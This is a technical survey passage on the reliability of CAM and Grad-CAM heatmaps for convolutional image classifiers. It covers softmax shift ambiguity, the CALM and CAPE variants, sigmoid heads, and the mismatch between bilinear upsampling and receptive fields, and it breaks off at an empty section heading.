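Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, tried this on VGG19 pretrained on ImageNet. They added up the activations of all channels in the top left cell of the last pooling layer, multiplied the total by 10, and added the result to every class score. The network's probabilities did not change, but Grad-CAM maps of the class score now highlighted the top left corner, whether the target was a football, a maze or a dog. Maps computed from the probabilities were unaffected.

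The demonstration used only a few pictures and a deliberately altered network, so we can't judge from it how misleading ordinary heatmaps are. It does mean that someone could tamper with a public model's explanations without changing any of its predictions. Using the probabilities avoids this problem but brings back another, because those maps fade as the network becomes more certain.

### What training does to the shift

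Srinivas and Fleuret were left with the question of why the gradients of the scores so often look sensible when they could have any structure. The way networks learn partly explains this, at least for shifts in the final weights.

Classifiers usually learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which is $-\log P_t$ for an image whose correct class is $t$. The gradient of this loss with respect to one final weight is

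$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_k^c} = (P_c - y_c)\,F_k,$$

where $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The probabilities add up to 1, and so do the values of $y_c$. Adding up the gradients of channel $k$ over all classes therefore gives $(1 - 1)F_k = 0$.

Plain gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, so the changes also add up to zero. Suppose the image in the two-channel example is labelled A. For channel 2, the gradient is about −0.48 for class A and 0.48 for class B. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight for A rises by about 0.048 and the weight for B falls by the same amount, so their mean doesn't change. The same is true at every step, so each channel's mean weight stays at its starting value throughout training. Momentum doesn't change this, because the gradients it reuses from earlier steps also add up to zero.

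Many networks also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step and so shrinks the mean too. In *Neural Mechanics*, Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020) model training as a continuous process and derive that the sum of a channel's final-layer weights stays constant without weight decay and falls exponentially towards zero with it. When they trained VGG-16 on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, the measured sums matched these predictions almost perfectly.

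Kunin and colleagues' result about training also matters for CAM. Infinitely many versions of the final weights give the same softmax probabilities, and training arrives at one of them. If the starting weights are independent random numbers centred on zero, their mean over 1,000 classes is typically about 32 times smaller than a single weight. Gradient descent does not change this mean, so a shift as large as the one in the example would be very unlikely in such a network.

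This is only a partial defence, since training keeps the shift small without making it meaningful. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) makes the related point that training does not push shifts of the scores to relate systematically to image features. With only two classes, as in many medical tasks, the shift may not even be small, because the mean of the starting weights is typically about 70 percent as large as a single weight. Weight decay also shrinks this mean slowly. With a learning rate of 0.1 and weight decay of 0.0001, which Kunin and colleagues used in one of their runs, the mean is still about 37 percent of its original size after 100,000 steps.

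The defence is weaker still for Adam, a popular alternative to plain gradient descent. Adam divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of its gradients. Suppose the gradients for three classes are −0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, which add up to zero. In its first step, Adam rescales all three updates to the same size, so one weight goes up by the learning rate and two go down by it. The mean falls. (With two classes, the gradients are always equal and opposite, so Adam rescales them equally and the mean doesn't move.)

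*Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) measured this drift in language models, where each word has a vector of output weights, as each class does in an image classifier. In nine small configurations that used standard Adam, the mean vector was between 63 and 82 percent as long as the average individual vector. When Adam was modified to divide all the words' updates by a shared estimate, the figure dropped to between 1 and 3 percent. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk attribute the drift to differences in how often words occur. The classes in image datasets are often much more balanced, so the drift may well be smaller in image classifiers.

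There is a simple way to remove the ambiguity in the final weights, whichever method trained the network. For each channel, one can subtract the mean of its weights over all classes. This is itself a softmax shift, so it leaves the probabilities unchanged. With $C$ classes, the raw map becomes

$$M_c(x,y) - \frac{1}{C}\sum_j M_j(x,y).$$

For class A, both versions of the two-channel network then give the same map:

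$$\begin{pmatrix} 2.5 & 0 \\ -0.75 & -0.75 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The values in this version have a fairly clear meaning, which is how much each cell favours class A over the average class. Their signs are also fixed, which answers much of Oh and Noh's objection. Weight decay tends towards this version because it has the smallest sum of squared weights of all the versions that give the same softmax output. But the average class is only one possible reference. For a photograph of a dog, an average over 1,000 classes includes hundreds of objects that nobody would confuse with a dog.

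Centring the weights doesn't fix the rescaling of the displayed map or make the values add up to the probability. Kim and colleagues change the classifier itself to fix both problems.

### CALM

Their method, class activation latent mapping (CALM), assumes that the evidence for a class is at a single location in the grid, called the cue location $z$. The cue location is a latent variable, so the training data do not include it. On a 7 by 7 grid, it has 49 possible values. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the task as predicting the class by looking at one location.

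The network has two branches after its convolutional layers. One branch gives each cell its own class probabilities, $P(y \mid x, z)$, where $x$ is the image and $y$ the class. The other gives the probability $P(z \mid x)$ that the cue is in each cell. Multiplying them gives the joint probability of a class and a location, and adding over the cells gives the prediction:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z P(y \mid x, z)\,P(z \mid x).$$

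The attribution map for a class consists of the terms in this sum. Each cell's value is the probability that the cue was in that cell and that the image belongs to that class.

An ordinary network pools first and then applies softmax, while CALM applies softmax in every cell and then pools. The order can change the predicted class. If we apply softmax to each cell of the original raw maps in the two-channel example, class A gets a probability of 0.99 in the top left cell, 0.5 in the top right, and 0.18 in each bottom cell. The average is 0.46, so the network would now choose class B. The top left cell strongly favours A, but softmax limits how much any single cell can add to the average.

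CALM can give that cell more weight through the second branch. If the cue has a probability of 0.7 of being in the top left cell and 0.1 of being in each of the others, the map for class A is about

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.70 & 0.05 \\ 0.02 & 0.02 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the probability of A is 0.78.

Kim and colleagues trained the network in two ways. One version, CALM-ML, simply maximises the probability of the correct class. The other, CALM-EM, uses expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating the latent variable and updating the network. Given the correct class, the current network estimates how likely the cue is to be in each cell. For an image labelled A in the example, these estimates are 0.89 for the top left cell, 0.06 for the top right, and 0.02 for each bottom cell. Training then treats them as fixed targets $q(z)$ and minimises

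$$-\sum_z q(z)\,\log P(y, z \mid x).$$

So the top left cell gets 89 percent of the weight in the next update. This probably encourages the network to concentrate on a few cells.

CALM satisfies completeness by construction, since its values add up to the probability. Kim and colleagues say it also satisfies the other two axioms, but their claim about implementation invariance seems too strong. Suppose a second network computed the same joint probabilities but swapped two cells before adding them up. It would make the same predictions with a different map. CALM's map is unique only if we count the joint probabilities as part of the function, and a defender of CAM could likewise count the raw map as part of the function.

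To test the maps, Kim and colleagues used CUB-200-2011, which contains photographs of 200 bird species annotated for 312 attributes, such as a black crown or a black wing. They selected 191 pairs of species whose attributes differ in at most three body parts. The fish crow and the Brandt cormorant, for example, differ in the head and the wing. For each pair, they subtracted one species' map from the other's and checked whether the largest differences fell on the body parts that differ. Out of a possible 100 percent, CALM-EM scored 34.3, CAM 29.6, and the best gradient-based method 21.4.

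CALM-ML scored only 27.3, worse than CAM. Its maps have the same probabilistic definition as CALM-EM's, so CALM-EM's improvement seems to come from the training method and not from the clearer meaning of the values. The test also assumes that the networks rely on the attributes human annotators listed. It may put CAM at a disadvantage too, because Kim and colleagues define CAM's maps as normalised, and it is hard to subtract two maps meaningfully when each has been divided by its own maximum.

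The changes affect accuracy, as these percentages of correctly classified images show:

| Model | CUB | OpenImages | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 70.6 | 72.1 | 74.5 |
| CALM-EM | 71.8 | 70.1 | 70.4 |
| CALM-ML | 59.6 | 70.9 | 70.6 |

CALM-EM gained slightly on the birds but lost about four points on ImageNet. Kim and colleagues attribute the loss to the simplicity of the last layer, which requires the earlier layers to do more. Each cell must now recognise the class more or less by itself. In their supplement, Kim and colleagues explain that they partly compensate for the coarse grid by reducing the strides in the last two blocks of ResNet-50, which produces maps of 28 by 28 cells.

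### A second head for the heatmap

Oh and Noh copy the network's head, the layers that turn the last grid into class scores. They give the copy new weights and train only the copy. The original head still chooses the class, and the copy supplies the heatmap.

The new head replaces softmax with a sigmoid, $1/(1 + e^{-s})$, applied to each class score $s$ separately. Each class is now a separate yes-or-no prediction, so adding the same constant to every score changes the outputs. Scores of 2 for class A and 0 for class B give sigmoid outputs of 0.88 and 0.5, while scores of 6 and 4 give 0.998 and 0.98. If only class A is present, the second pair is much further from the correct output for class B, and training will penalise it. Because every image is a positive example for one class and a negative example for all the others, Oh and Noh give the positive examples more weight in the loss.

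The maps were tested on CUB and on Stanford Cars, which has 196 models of car. One measure is average drop, the average percentage of its confidence that the network loses when given only what the heatmap highlights; lower is better. The other is the percentage of images for which this makes the network more confident; higher is better. The results for ordinary CAM were as follows.

| Network and dataset | Average drop, softmax head | Average drop, sigmoid head | Confidence rises, softmax head | Confidence rises, sigmoid head |
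|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CUB | 45.4 | 37.2 | 7.1 | 18.9 |
| VGG-16, Cars | 31.5 | 43.6 | 9.7 | 10.7 |
| ResNet-50, CUB | 44.2 | 13.9 | 14.8 | 18.4 |
| ResNet-50, Cars | 48.9 | 3.8 | 4.3 | 40.6 |

The gains on ResNet-50 are very large, but on VGG-16 with Stanford Cars, the average drop got worse by 12 points. Oh and Noh don't mention this case when they discuss the results, although it is the largest reversal in their table, and they describe the exceptions as minor. On CUB with VGG-16, average drop also got worse for two variants of CAM, by 2.9 points for Grad-CAM++ and 4.4 for Layer-CAM. When they tested how well the maps located objects in ImageNet, the new head helped CAM on all three networks but slightly reduced Grad-CAM's top-1 localisation accuracy on two of them.

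It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from removing the shift, because the new head has a different loss and extra training, and the method handles negative weights differently. Oh and Noh set every negative weight to zero before making a heatmap. They present their method as restoring the sign of each channel's contribution, but then use the sign only to decide which channels to discard. Unlike clipping the finished map, this removes evidence against a class even in cells that favour the class overall. If both channels in the two-channel example had a value of 2 in some cell, the raw map for A would have $2 - 1 = 1$ there, but without the negative weight it would have 2.

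A more basic limitation is that the heatmap explains the sigmoid head's score, while the softmax head makes the prediction. The two heads use the same features but weight them differently, and may rely on different parts of the image. This may not matter to someone who wants to locate an object, but someone who wants to know why the network chose a class gets an explanation of a different classifier.

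### Comparing values between classes

Chowdhury, Liao and colleagues also argue in *CAPE* that values in CAM heatmaps cannot be compared between classes. In their example, a photograph of a Siberian husky, CAM highlights similar regions for "Siberian husky" and "Alaskan malamute", so the heatmaps show little about why the network predicts one breed over the other.

Normalisation causes part of the problem, because software divides each map by its own maximum. In the two-channel example, the top left cell contributes 4 to the score for A and each bottom cell contributes 0.5 to the score for B, yet all three have a displayed value of 1. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that using one maximum for all classes would make the maps comparable. But they want to measure how much each region contributed to the probability, and the values would still not show that.

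CAPE, like CALM, applies softmax in each cell and takes a weighted sum. It needs no second branch, because it gets the weights from the raw maps. Let $M'_c$ be the raw map with the bias added to every cell, and $\bar{M}'$ its average over all classes. The value for class $c$ at a cell is

$$\frac{\exp M'_c(x,y)}{\sum_j \exp M'_j(x,y)} \cdot \frac{\exp \bar{M}'(x,y)}{\sum_{u,v} \exp \bar{M}'(u,v)}.$$

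The first fraction is the probability of the class in that cell, and the second is the cell's weight. Cells with high scores across all classes get more weight, on the assumption that they probably contain part of an object. For class A in the original two-channel network, this gives about

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.63 & 0.07 \\ 0.02 & 0.02 \end{pmatrix},$$

which adds up to a probability of 0.74. These values can be compared directly with those for class B, and the differences between the two maps add up to the difference between the probabilities.

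The weights depend on the average score over all classes, which a softmax shift changes. If we add 1 to the weights of channel 2, as before, CAPE's probability for class A falls from 0.74 to about 0.42, and CAPE would choose B. When CAPE is trained, this dependence is an advantage, because the shift affects the predictions and the training loss can correct it. But applying the formula to an existing classifier without further training calls for caution, because the result then depends on a shift that the original training left arbitrary.

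Chowdhury and colleagues therefore train CAPE to imitate the original classifier's probabilities. With ResNet-50, CAPE fitted to an already trained network was 82.1 percent accurate on CUB and 74.4 percent on ImageNet, compared with 83.3 and 76.1 percent for the original. The two classifiers still disagreed often enough that Chowdhury and colleagues warn against using CAPE to explain the original.

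CAPE's maps also did worse than CAM's on average drop, at 22.2 percent against 21.2 on CUB and 17.5 against 12.6 on ImageNet. Chowdhury and colleagues attribute this to CAPE's focus on the regions that distinguish similar classes, which leaves out regions those classes share. Their second version, μ-CAPE, restores the shared regions by using values from before the softmax. Its average drop was 15.9 percent on CUB and 12.7 on ImageNet, but its values no longer add up to the prediction.

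## Whether a grid cell stands for the pixels it is stretched over

All the maps described so far, including those from CALM and CAPE, have one value per grid cell. To lay such a map over a photograph, software interpolates between the cells to give every pixel a value. The result is informative about the photograph only if each cell's value depends mainly on the pixels beneath it, and researchers disagree about how far this is true.

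### What upsampling does to the grid

On a 7 by 7 grid, each of the 49 values covers 1,024 pixels of a 224 by 224 pixel image. On a 14 by 14 grid, each value covers 256.

The usual method is bilinear interpolation. It places each cell's value at the centre of the cell and fills in the space between the centres. Consider a pixel that lies among four neighbouring centres, a fraction $a$ of the way from left to right and a fraction $b$ of the way from top to bottom. Its value is

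$$(1-a)(1-b)\,M(x,y) + a(1-b)\,M(x+1,y) + (1-a)b\,M(x,y+1) + ab\,M(x+1,y+1).$$

The four weights are never negative and add up to 1, so the result is a weighted average of the four cells. In the two-channel example, the raw map for class A had 4 and 0 in the top row and −1 twice in the bottom row. The point midway between the four centres gets the value $(4 + 0 - 1 - 1)/4 = 0.5$, which appears nowhere in the network's calculation.

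The enlarged map therefore adds no information to the grid. Two photographs with the same 49 values get the same heatmap, even if their objects lie in different parts of the cells. An average can't exceed the largest value that goes into it, so the map has no peaks between cells. If a bird's head lies where four cells meet, the brightest point will be at one of the four centres, unless the cells tie.

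Small objects that are close together tend to merge in the map. Two birds under the same cell produce a single number. If they are under neighbouring cells that both have a value of 4, the map stays at 4 from one centre to the other, even if there is only sky in between. Two peaks in the same row of the grid are separate only if there is a weaker cell between them, so on a 7 by 7 grid they must be at least 64 pixels apart.

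Enlarging the map also spreads a single active cell into its neighbours. If a cell's value is 4 and its neighbours' values are 0, the enlarged map falls to 2 at the cell's edge and reaches 0 only at the neighbouring centres. To draw a box, Zhou and colleagues keep everything above 20 percent of the map's maximum. An isolated cell therefore produces a box about 51 pixels wide on a 7 by 7 grid and 26 pixels wide on a 14 by 14 grid, whatever the size of the object. Zhou and colleagues blamed the coarse 7 by 7 grid for the original GoogLeNet's top-5 localisation error of 49.3 percent, compared with 43.0 percent for their 14 by 14 version.

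The shape of a bright spot can also come from the interpolation. Half a cell's width from an isolated peak, the map is at 50 percent of its maximum horizontally but 42 percent diagonally, so the spot looks like a diamond. *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (Kim, Koo and colleagues, 2020) reports diamond and cross patterns of this kind in Grad-CAM maps and attributes them to bilinear upsampling.

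These effects matter most when the objects are small. In *On Thin Ice*, Zhou, Aghakishiyeva and colleagues (2025) used two relatives of CAM to check a model that detects harbour seals in drone photographs. They say such maps are particularly sensitive to two things, upsampling and the choice of layer.

### The order of upsampling and clipping

Interpolation is a linear operation, so it can come before or after the sum over channels. Enlarging every feature map and then applying the class weights gives the same result as enlarging the raw map:

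$$U\Bigl(\sum_k w_k^c f_k\Bigr) = \sum_k w_k^c\, U(f_k),$$

where $U$ stands for upsampling. We can therefore think of the enlarged raw map as a weighted sum of enlarged feature maps, and nothing about the decomposition of the score changes.

Clipping, however, gives a different map depending on whether it happens before or after enlarging. Suppose two neighbouring cells have values of 4 and −1. If software enlarges the map first, the midpoint is $(4 - 1)/2 = 1.5$. If it clips first, the −1 becomes 0 and the midpoint is 2. Clipping first also extends the warm region, because the map reaches zero at the second cell's centre instead of four fifths of the way there. On a 7 by 7 grid, that is a difference of about 6 pixels.

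The gap between the two orders grows with the amount of negative evidence. For values of 4 and −4, the midpoint is 0 if the map is upsampled before clipping and 2 if it is clipped first, and clipping first extends the warm region 16 pixels further. Clipping first can never make a pixel cooler, since it only replaces negative values with zeros before averaging. Selvaraju and colleagues' formula for Grad-CAM applies the ReLU on the coarse grid, so it clips first. The resulting map shows positive evidence spreading over areas where evidence against the class might otherwise have cancelled it.

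### Where the cells go

Software also needs a rule for where the centres of the cells lie in the image, and two conventions are common. One divides the image into equal blocks, so the first cell of a 7 by 7 grid covers pixels 0 to 31 and has its centre at 15.5. The other, corner alignment, puts the centre of the first cell on the first pixel and the centre of the last cell on the last pixel, and spaces the others evenly between them. Compared with equal blocks, this moves the first centre from 15.5 to 0 and the last from 207.5 to 223.

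The middle cell is at 111.5 in both conventions, so a peak over an object in the centre of the photograph stays in place. A peak in the corner moves half a cell both horizontally and vertically.

The choice also affects whether the average of the enlarged raw map still gives the score. With equal blocks, pixels outside the outermost centres normally take the value of the nearest cell. Each cell then has a total weight of 1,024 pixels, so the average over all pixels equals the average over the grid. With corner alignment, a cell in the middle of the grid has a total weight of about 1,381 pixels and a corner cell only 364, so the corners count too little and the average no longer gives the score.

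Neither rule takes the network into account, so finding out which one places a cell correctly requires working out which pixels the cell depends on.

### The receptive field

The receptive field of a grid cell is the set of input pixels that can affect its value. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its size by working backwards from the last layer. One cell of the last grid has a width of 1 in its own layer, so $r_L = 1$. If layer $l$ has kernels of width $k_l$ and a stride of $s_l$, the width one layer earlier is

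$$r_{l-1} = s_l\, r_l + (k_l - s_l).$$

Take a network with two 3 by 3 convolutions, a 2 by 2 pooling layer with a stride of 2, two more 3 by 3 convolutions, and another such pooling layer. VGG-16 starts with this sequence. Working backwards from one cell of the output:

| Layer, from last to first | Kernel | Stride | Width before the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second pooling layer | 2 | 2 | 2 |
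| Fourth convolution | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Third convolution | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| First pooling layer | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Second convolution | 3 | 1 | 14 |
| First convolution | 3 | 1 | 16 |

The two pooling layers shrink the image by a factor of 4, so a heatmap would spread each cell over a block of 4 by 4 pixels. But the cell's value depends on 16 by 16 pixels, a block with sixteen times the area.

Continuing through all of VGG-16 gives a receptive field of 212 pixels, for cells that cover 32. Araujo and colleagues computed even larger fields for ResNets, 483 pixels for ResNet-50 and 1,027 for ResNet-101. Both are so much wider than a 224-pixel image that even a corner cell can depend on every pixel. A finer grid doesn't shrink the field by much. Zhou and colleagues modified VGGnet for CAM so that each cell covers only 16 pixels, but they also added a 3 by 3 convolution before the pooling. The same recursion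 gives a receptive field of 228 pixels for this version.

The recursion also gives the centre of the field. Let $S$ be the product of all the strides, $r$ the width of the field in the image, and $P$ the total padding on the left, with each layer's padding converted to image pixels. The field of cell number $u$, counting from 0, has its centre at

$$c = uS - P + \frac{r-1}{2}.$$

For VGG-16, the published values are $S = 32$, $P = 90$ and $r = 212$, so the first centre is at $-90 + 105.5 = 15.5$. For ResNet-50, $P = 239$ and $r = 483$, so the first centre is at pixel 2. ResNet-101 has the same first centre.

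| | First cell | Middle cell | Last cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal blocks | 15.5 | 111.5 | 207.5 |
| Corner alignment | 0 | 111.5 | 223 |
| Receptive fields in VGG-16 | 15.5 | 111.5 | 207.5 |
| Receptive fields in ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 | 2 | 98 | 194 |

Equal blocks are exactly right for VGG-16. For these two ResNets, they put every cell 13.5 pixels too far right and too far down. Corner alignment is nearly right for the ResNets' first cell but 29 pixels off for their last one. These offsets depend on the implementation, because different implementations of a network pad their layers differently. If every layer has padding $(k-1)/2$ on each side, as Araujo and colleagues point out, the centres lie at 0, 32, 64 and so on, and equal blocks are off by 15.5 pixels.

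Such a shift hardly matters for a dog that fills the photograph, but it can move the brightest point to the edge of an object 30 pixels wide. Unlike the size of the receptive field, the shift is easy to correct by placing each value at its calculated centre before interpolating.

### How much each pixel matters

A cell's receptive field includes every pixel that can affect the cell, however slightly. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) measured how this effect varies within the field, using the gradient of the cell's value with respect to each pixel.

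Pixels near the centre have more influence because there are more paths from them to the cell. Suppose a network has three convolutional layers with kernels of width 3, no ReLUs, and weights that are all equal to 1. In one dimension, seven pixels can reach a given cell, and the number of paths from each is

$$1,\; 3,\; 6,\; 7,\; 6,\; 3,\; 1.$$

In two dimensions, the numbers multiply, so the central pixel has 49 paths and a corner pixel has one. As the number of layers grows, this pattern approaches a Gaussian, or bell curve. Luo and colleagues show that for $n$ layers with kernels of width $k$, its standard deviation is

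$$\sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}}.$$

In a stack of equally weighted layers of width 3, the standard deviation of the input pixels' influence rises from about 1.4 pixels with three layers to about 2.8 with twelve. The full receptive field grows from 7 to 25 pixels over the same range. The effective receptive field, the part with appreciable influence, grows with the square root of depth, while the full field grows linearly. *How deep convolutional neural networks lose spatial information with training* (2022) reaches the same result by treating each layer as a step of diffusion that spreads a pixel's intensity over its neighbourhood.

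The proof assumes that all layers share the same weights, and extending it to ReLU networks requires further assumptions about independence. In simulations with untrained networks, the effective field grew roughly as predicted. Training then widened the field, as Luo and colleagues found with a ResNet of 16 residual blocks that they trained to label street scenes pixel by pixel. Its full receptive field was 505 pixels wide, but its effective field had a diameter of about 100 pixels before training and almost 150 afterwards.

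The effective field of 150 pixels is much smaller than the theoretical field of 505, which gives some support to CAM's defenders. But each cell in that network covered 16 pixels, so even the effective field was about nine cells across.

### Measurements on ordinary classifiers

In *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021) measured the effective field in ResNets trained on ImageNet. They averaged the channels of the central cell in the last 7 by 7 grid and computed the gradient of this average with respect to every pixel. They then set negative gradients to zero, averaged the results over the CUB test photographs, and fitted a Gaussian.

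| Network | Full receptive field (pixels) | Standard deviation of the fitted Gaussian (pixels, horizontal and vertical) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 435 | 76.5, 73.7 |
| ResNet-34 | 899 | 96.1, 97.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 427 | 64.8, 62.2 |
| ResNet-101 | 971 | 60.1, 60.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 1,451 | 60.6, 58.7 |

(Their full fields are slightly narrower than Araujo and colleagues' because the two groups used different implementations.) The effective field didn't keep growing with depth. ResNet-152's full field is more than three times as wide as ResNet-50's, but its effective field is slightly narrower. Kim, Choi and colleagues note that this departs from the square-root rule.

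For ResNet-50, about 4 percent of the fitted Gaussian lies within the cell's own block of 32 by 32 pixels. Each block would have about 2 percent if all pixels in the image had equal influence, so the pixels beneath the cell have only about twice the average influence. A pixel one cell away from the centre has 88 percent of the central pixel's influence, and a pixel three cells away both horizontally and vertically has about 10 percent.

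The figures for VGG-16 are similar in proportion. Kim, Koo and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to its effective field on a 14 by 14 grid and got standard deviations of 31.8 and 33.4 pixels. About 4 percent of the Gaussian again lies within the cell's own 16-pixel-wide block.

In ResNet-50 and VGG-16, bilinear upsampling spreads a cell's value over an area roughly a fifth as wide as the cell's effective field, the area that influences it. On ResNet-50's 7 by 7 grid, the upsampling weights for one cell have a standard deviation of about 13 pixels in each direction, compared with more than 60 for the effective field. On VGG-16's finer grid, the figures are about 6.5 and 32. Kim, Koo and colleagues conclude that bilinear upsampling lacks a physical link between cells and pixels, and propose spreading each value over a Gaussian instead.

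The averages probably overstate how widely a cell draws on any single photograph. Setting negative gradients to zero prevents small random gradients far from the centre from cancelling out, and averaging over many images smooths away the differences between those images. A gradient also measures how sensitive the cell is to small changes, rather than what produced its value. Most of a cell's value may come from a dog's muzzle even if slight changes in the background would also affect it.

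The influence can also change abruptly from one pixel to the next. Kim, Choi and colleagues found a checkerboard pattern within the receptive fields, which they traced to odd-sized kernels with a stride of 2. When a kernel of width 3 moves two pixels at a time, it covers every second pixel twice and the pixels between them once. Repeated over several layers, this leaves some pixels with much less influence than their immediate neighbours, a difference that a smooth heatmap doesn't show.

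### Cells at the border

The receptive field of a border cell extends beyond the photograph into the padding. In VGG-16, the top-left cell's field runs from pixel −90 to pixel 121 along both axes, so only a third of its area lies within the photograph. The middle cell's field runs from 6 to 217 and lies entirely within the photograph.

Padding makes the field of a border cell lopsided. Suppose a ResNet-50 pads its layers so that the first centre is at pixel 0, and its corner cell has the central cell's Gaussian field, cut off at the image edges. The pixels that affect the corner cell would lie on average about 50 pixels in from each edge. With equal blocks, the cell covers pixels 0 to 31 in the heatmap. A bright corner may therefore come partly from an object closer to the middle of the photograph.

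### Finding the pixels that drive one cell

*FAME* (Zhang and Günther, 2026) tests the link between cells and pixels on individual photographs. It searches for a small change to the photograph that would bring all the channels of one cell to zero. It then treats the pixels it has to change most as the ones that influence the cell.

The search minimises the sum of the absolute values of the cell's channels,

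$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_k |f_k(x,y)|,$$

and ignores all other cells. At each step, it computes the gradient of $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to the pixels, divides it by its largest absolute value, and subtracts 1/255 of the result from the image. The most influential pixel thus changes by one brightness level out of 255, and the others change by less. After 500 steps, Zhang and Günther subtract the original image from the altered one, take absolute values, convert the result to greyscale, blur it, and divide by the maximum. Repeating this for every cell gives 49 maps for one photograph.

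In the main example for ResNet-101, a photograph of a bear, some cells depended mostly on a small part of the animal, such as the head or an ear, while others depended on much of the body and the background. An average such as Kim, Choi and colleagues' cannot show this variation in region size.

Zhang and Günther then compared three face recognition networks of different depths. In the shallowest, each cell depended on a fairly fixed area of the face. In the two deeper networks, which had 50 and 101 layers, cells in the top row of the grid depended on the centre of the face instead of the pixels beneath them. They conclude that the assumption behind CAM's upsampling fails in deeper networks and that such maps are unreliable.

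They set out to refute the assumption that a cell is influenced only by the pixels under it. That assumption is stricter than anything in the original CAM paper, where Zhou and colleagues expect a channel to respond to a pattern "within its receptive field" before they enlarge the map. The recursion already rules out the strict version for any network with overlapping kernels. Readers of heatmaps need to know how large the mismatch is and how often it occurs, and the experiment provides less evidence on those questions.

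The main text shows selected cells for one object photograph and one face, and the supplement adds the remaining cells and two more classifiers. Zhang and Günther do not report what percentage of cells fail or how much of the change falls outside a cell's own block. The blur has a standard deviation of 7.7 pixels, which is small compared with a 32-pixel block, but dividing every map by its maximum hides the total influence. The search may also suppress a cell by changing pixels that did not contribute to its original value. It grew out of a method for fooling networks with altered images, and over 500 steps it has many chances to exploit unusual weaknesses.

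Two further differences limit how far the result applies to CAM. The search treats all channels alike, whereas a class activation map weights them by class, so a channel that depends on the whole photograph may hardly matter for the class in question. The face networks also flatten their last grid instead of pooling it, so the decomposition behind CAM doesn't apply to them directly.

The shift towards the centre of the face doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding that the effective field stops widening with depth, because Kim, Choi and colleagues used ordinary photographs and measured only the central cell, which has no direction to shift in. The lopsided fields at the border would push the top row's influence downwards in any padded network. It is less clear why the shift should grow with depth, and comparing three networks can't show whether depth or something else about their training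 is responsible.

Proposals for new CAM variants don't always address the problem of going from cells to pixels. *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (Sahar, Madni and colleagues, 2026), for example, motivates its method with three other shortcomings of existing methods: how they weight channels, how they select them, and their use of the same parameters for every image.

### The case for upsampling anyway

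Draelos and Carin defend upsampling by arguing that typical convolutional networks preserve spatial relationships. This is true in two senses. A convolution applies the same kernel everywhere, so if an object moves 32 pixels to the right, its pattern in a 7 by 7 grid moves one cell to the right, apart from effects at the borders. The centres of the receptive fields are also evenly spaced and in the same order as the cells. A cell on the left of the grid can depend on pixels on the right of the image, but its field is still centred further left than the field of the cell to its right.

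The concentration of influence near the centre also helps. Luo and colleagues suggest that deep layers may retain information about position because effective fields are smaller than full ones. Based on the average figures for ResNet-50, a heatmap should distinguish one side of a photograph from the other reasonably well, but there is much less reason to expect it to distinguish neighbouring cells.

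Other evidence suggests that some networks rely mostly on small, local patterns. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, divided photographs into square patches and replaced about a quarter of them with their average colours, first one at a time and then all at once. If each patch contributes independently, the separate changes in the class score should add up to the combined change. For VGG-16, the sum and the combined change agreed well when the patches were more than about 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks showed more interaction between distant patches.

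They also scrambled photographs with a texture-synthesis algorithm that largely destroys objects' overall shape but keeps local features. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1 to 79.4 percent. A network that depended mainly on how distant parts fit together would presumably have done much worse.

These results support the defence for VGG-16 only indirectly, because they concern the class score rather than individual cells. A patch on the left could affect the score independently of the rest of the image even if part of its effect came through a cell on the right. The heatmap would then put that part of the evidence in the wrong place.

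### Networks with small receptive fields

Brendel and Bethge avoid the problem by building networks in which a cell can't depend on distant pixels. Their BagNets are versions of ResNet-50 in which 1 by 1 kernels replace many of the 3 by 3 ones. A 1 by 1 kernel doesn't widen the receptive field, so the field of a cell in the last grid can be just 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, depending on how many larger kernels remain.

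The rest works as in CAM, except that each value in the raw map is the class score of a known patch of the photograph. Brendel and Bethge contrast this with CAM, where they find it "unclear how the heatmaps in the latent space are related to the pixel space".

Restricting BagNets to small patches lowers their accuracy. With 33-pixel patches, the correct class was among the network's top five predictions for 87.6 percent of ImageNet photographs, compared with about 93 percent for an ordinary ResNet-50. With 17-pixel patches, the figure was 80.5 percent, similar to AlexNet's. BagNets are also slower because they shrink the grid less. They processed about 155 images per second, compared with 570 for ResNet-50.

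Because the patches are known, one can inspect the evidence directly. Brendel and Bethge looked for the patches that scored highest for each class. For the tench, a fish often photographed in an angler's hands, many of these patches showed fingers against a greenish background. A photograph of a cleaver was misclassified as a Granny Smith apple because of slices of green cucumber, whose edges looked like those of an apple. With an ordinary ResNet-50, a bright cell over the fingers would not show whether the network had responded to the fingers or to the fish beside them.

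Even a BagNet's map doesn't show which pixels within a patch were responsible, because each value covers a whole patch and the patches overlap. But with 33-pixel patches, the evidence can never be more than 16 pixels from the patch's centre in either direction, while an ordinary network has no comparable limit.

BagNets can't show where an ordinary network found its evidence, although the two may use similar features. Brendel and Bethge masked the 8 by 8 patches that a BagNet's heatmap ranked highest, and the confidence of VGG-16, ResNet-50 and two other networks fell. It fell more than when they masked patches chosen by several attribution methods applied to those networks themselves. Masking again affected the deeper networks less than VGG-16. The comparison did not include CAM.

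### Measuring the match for a given network

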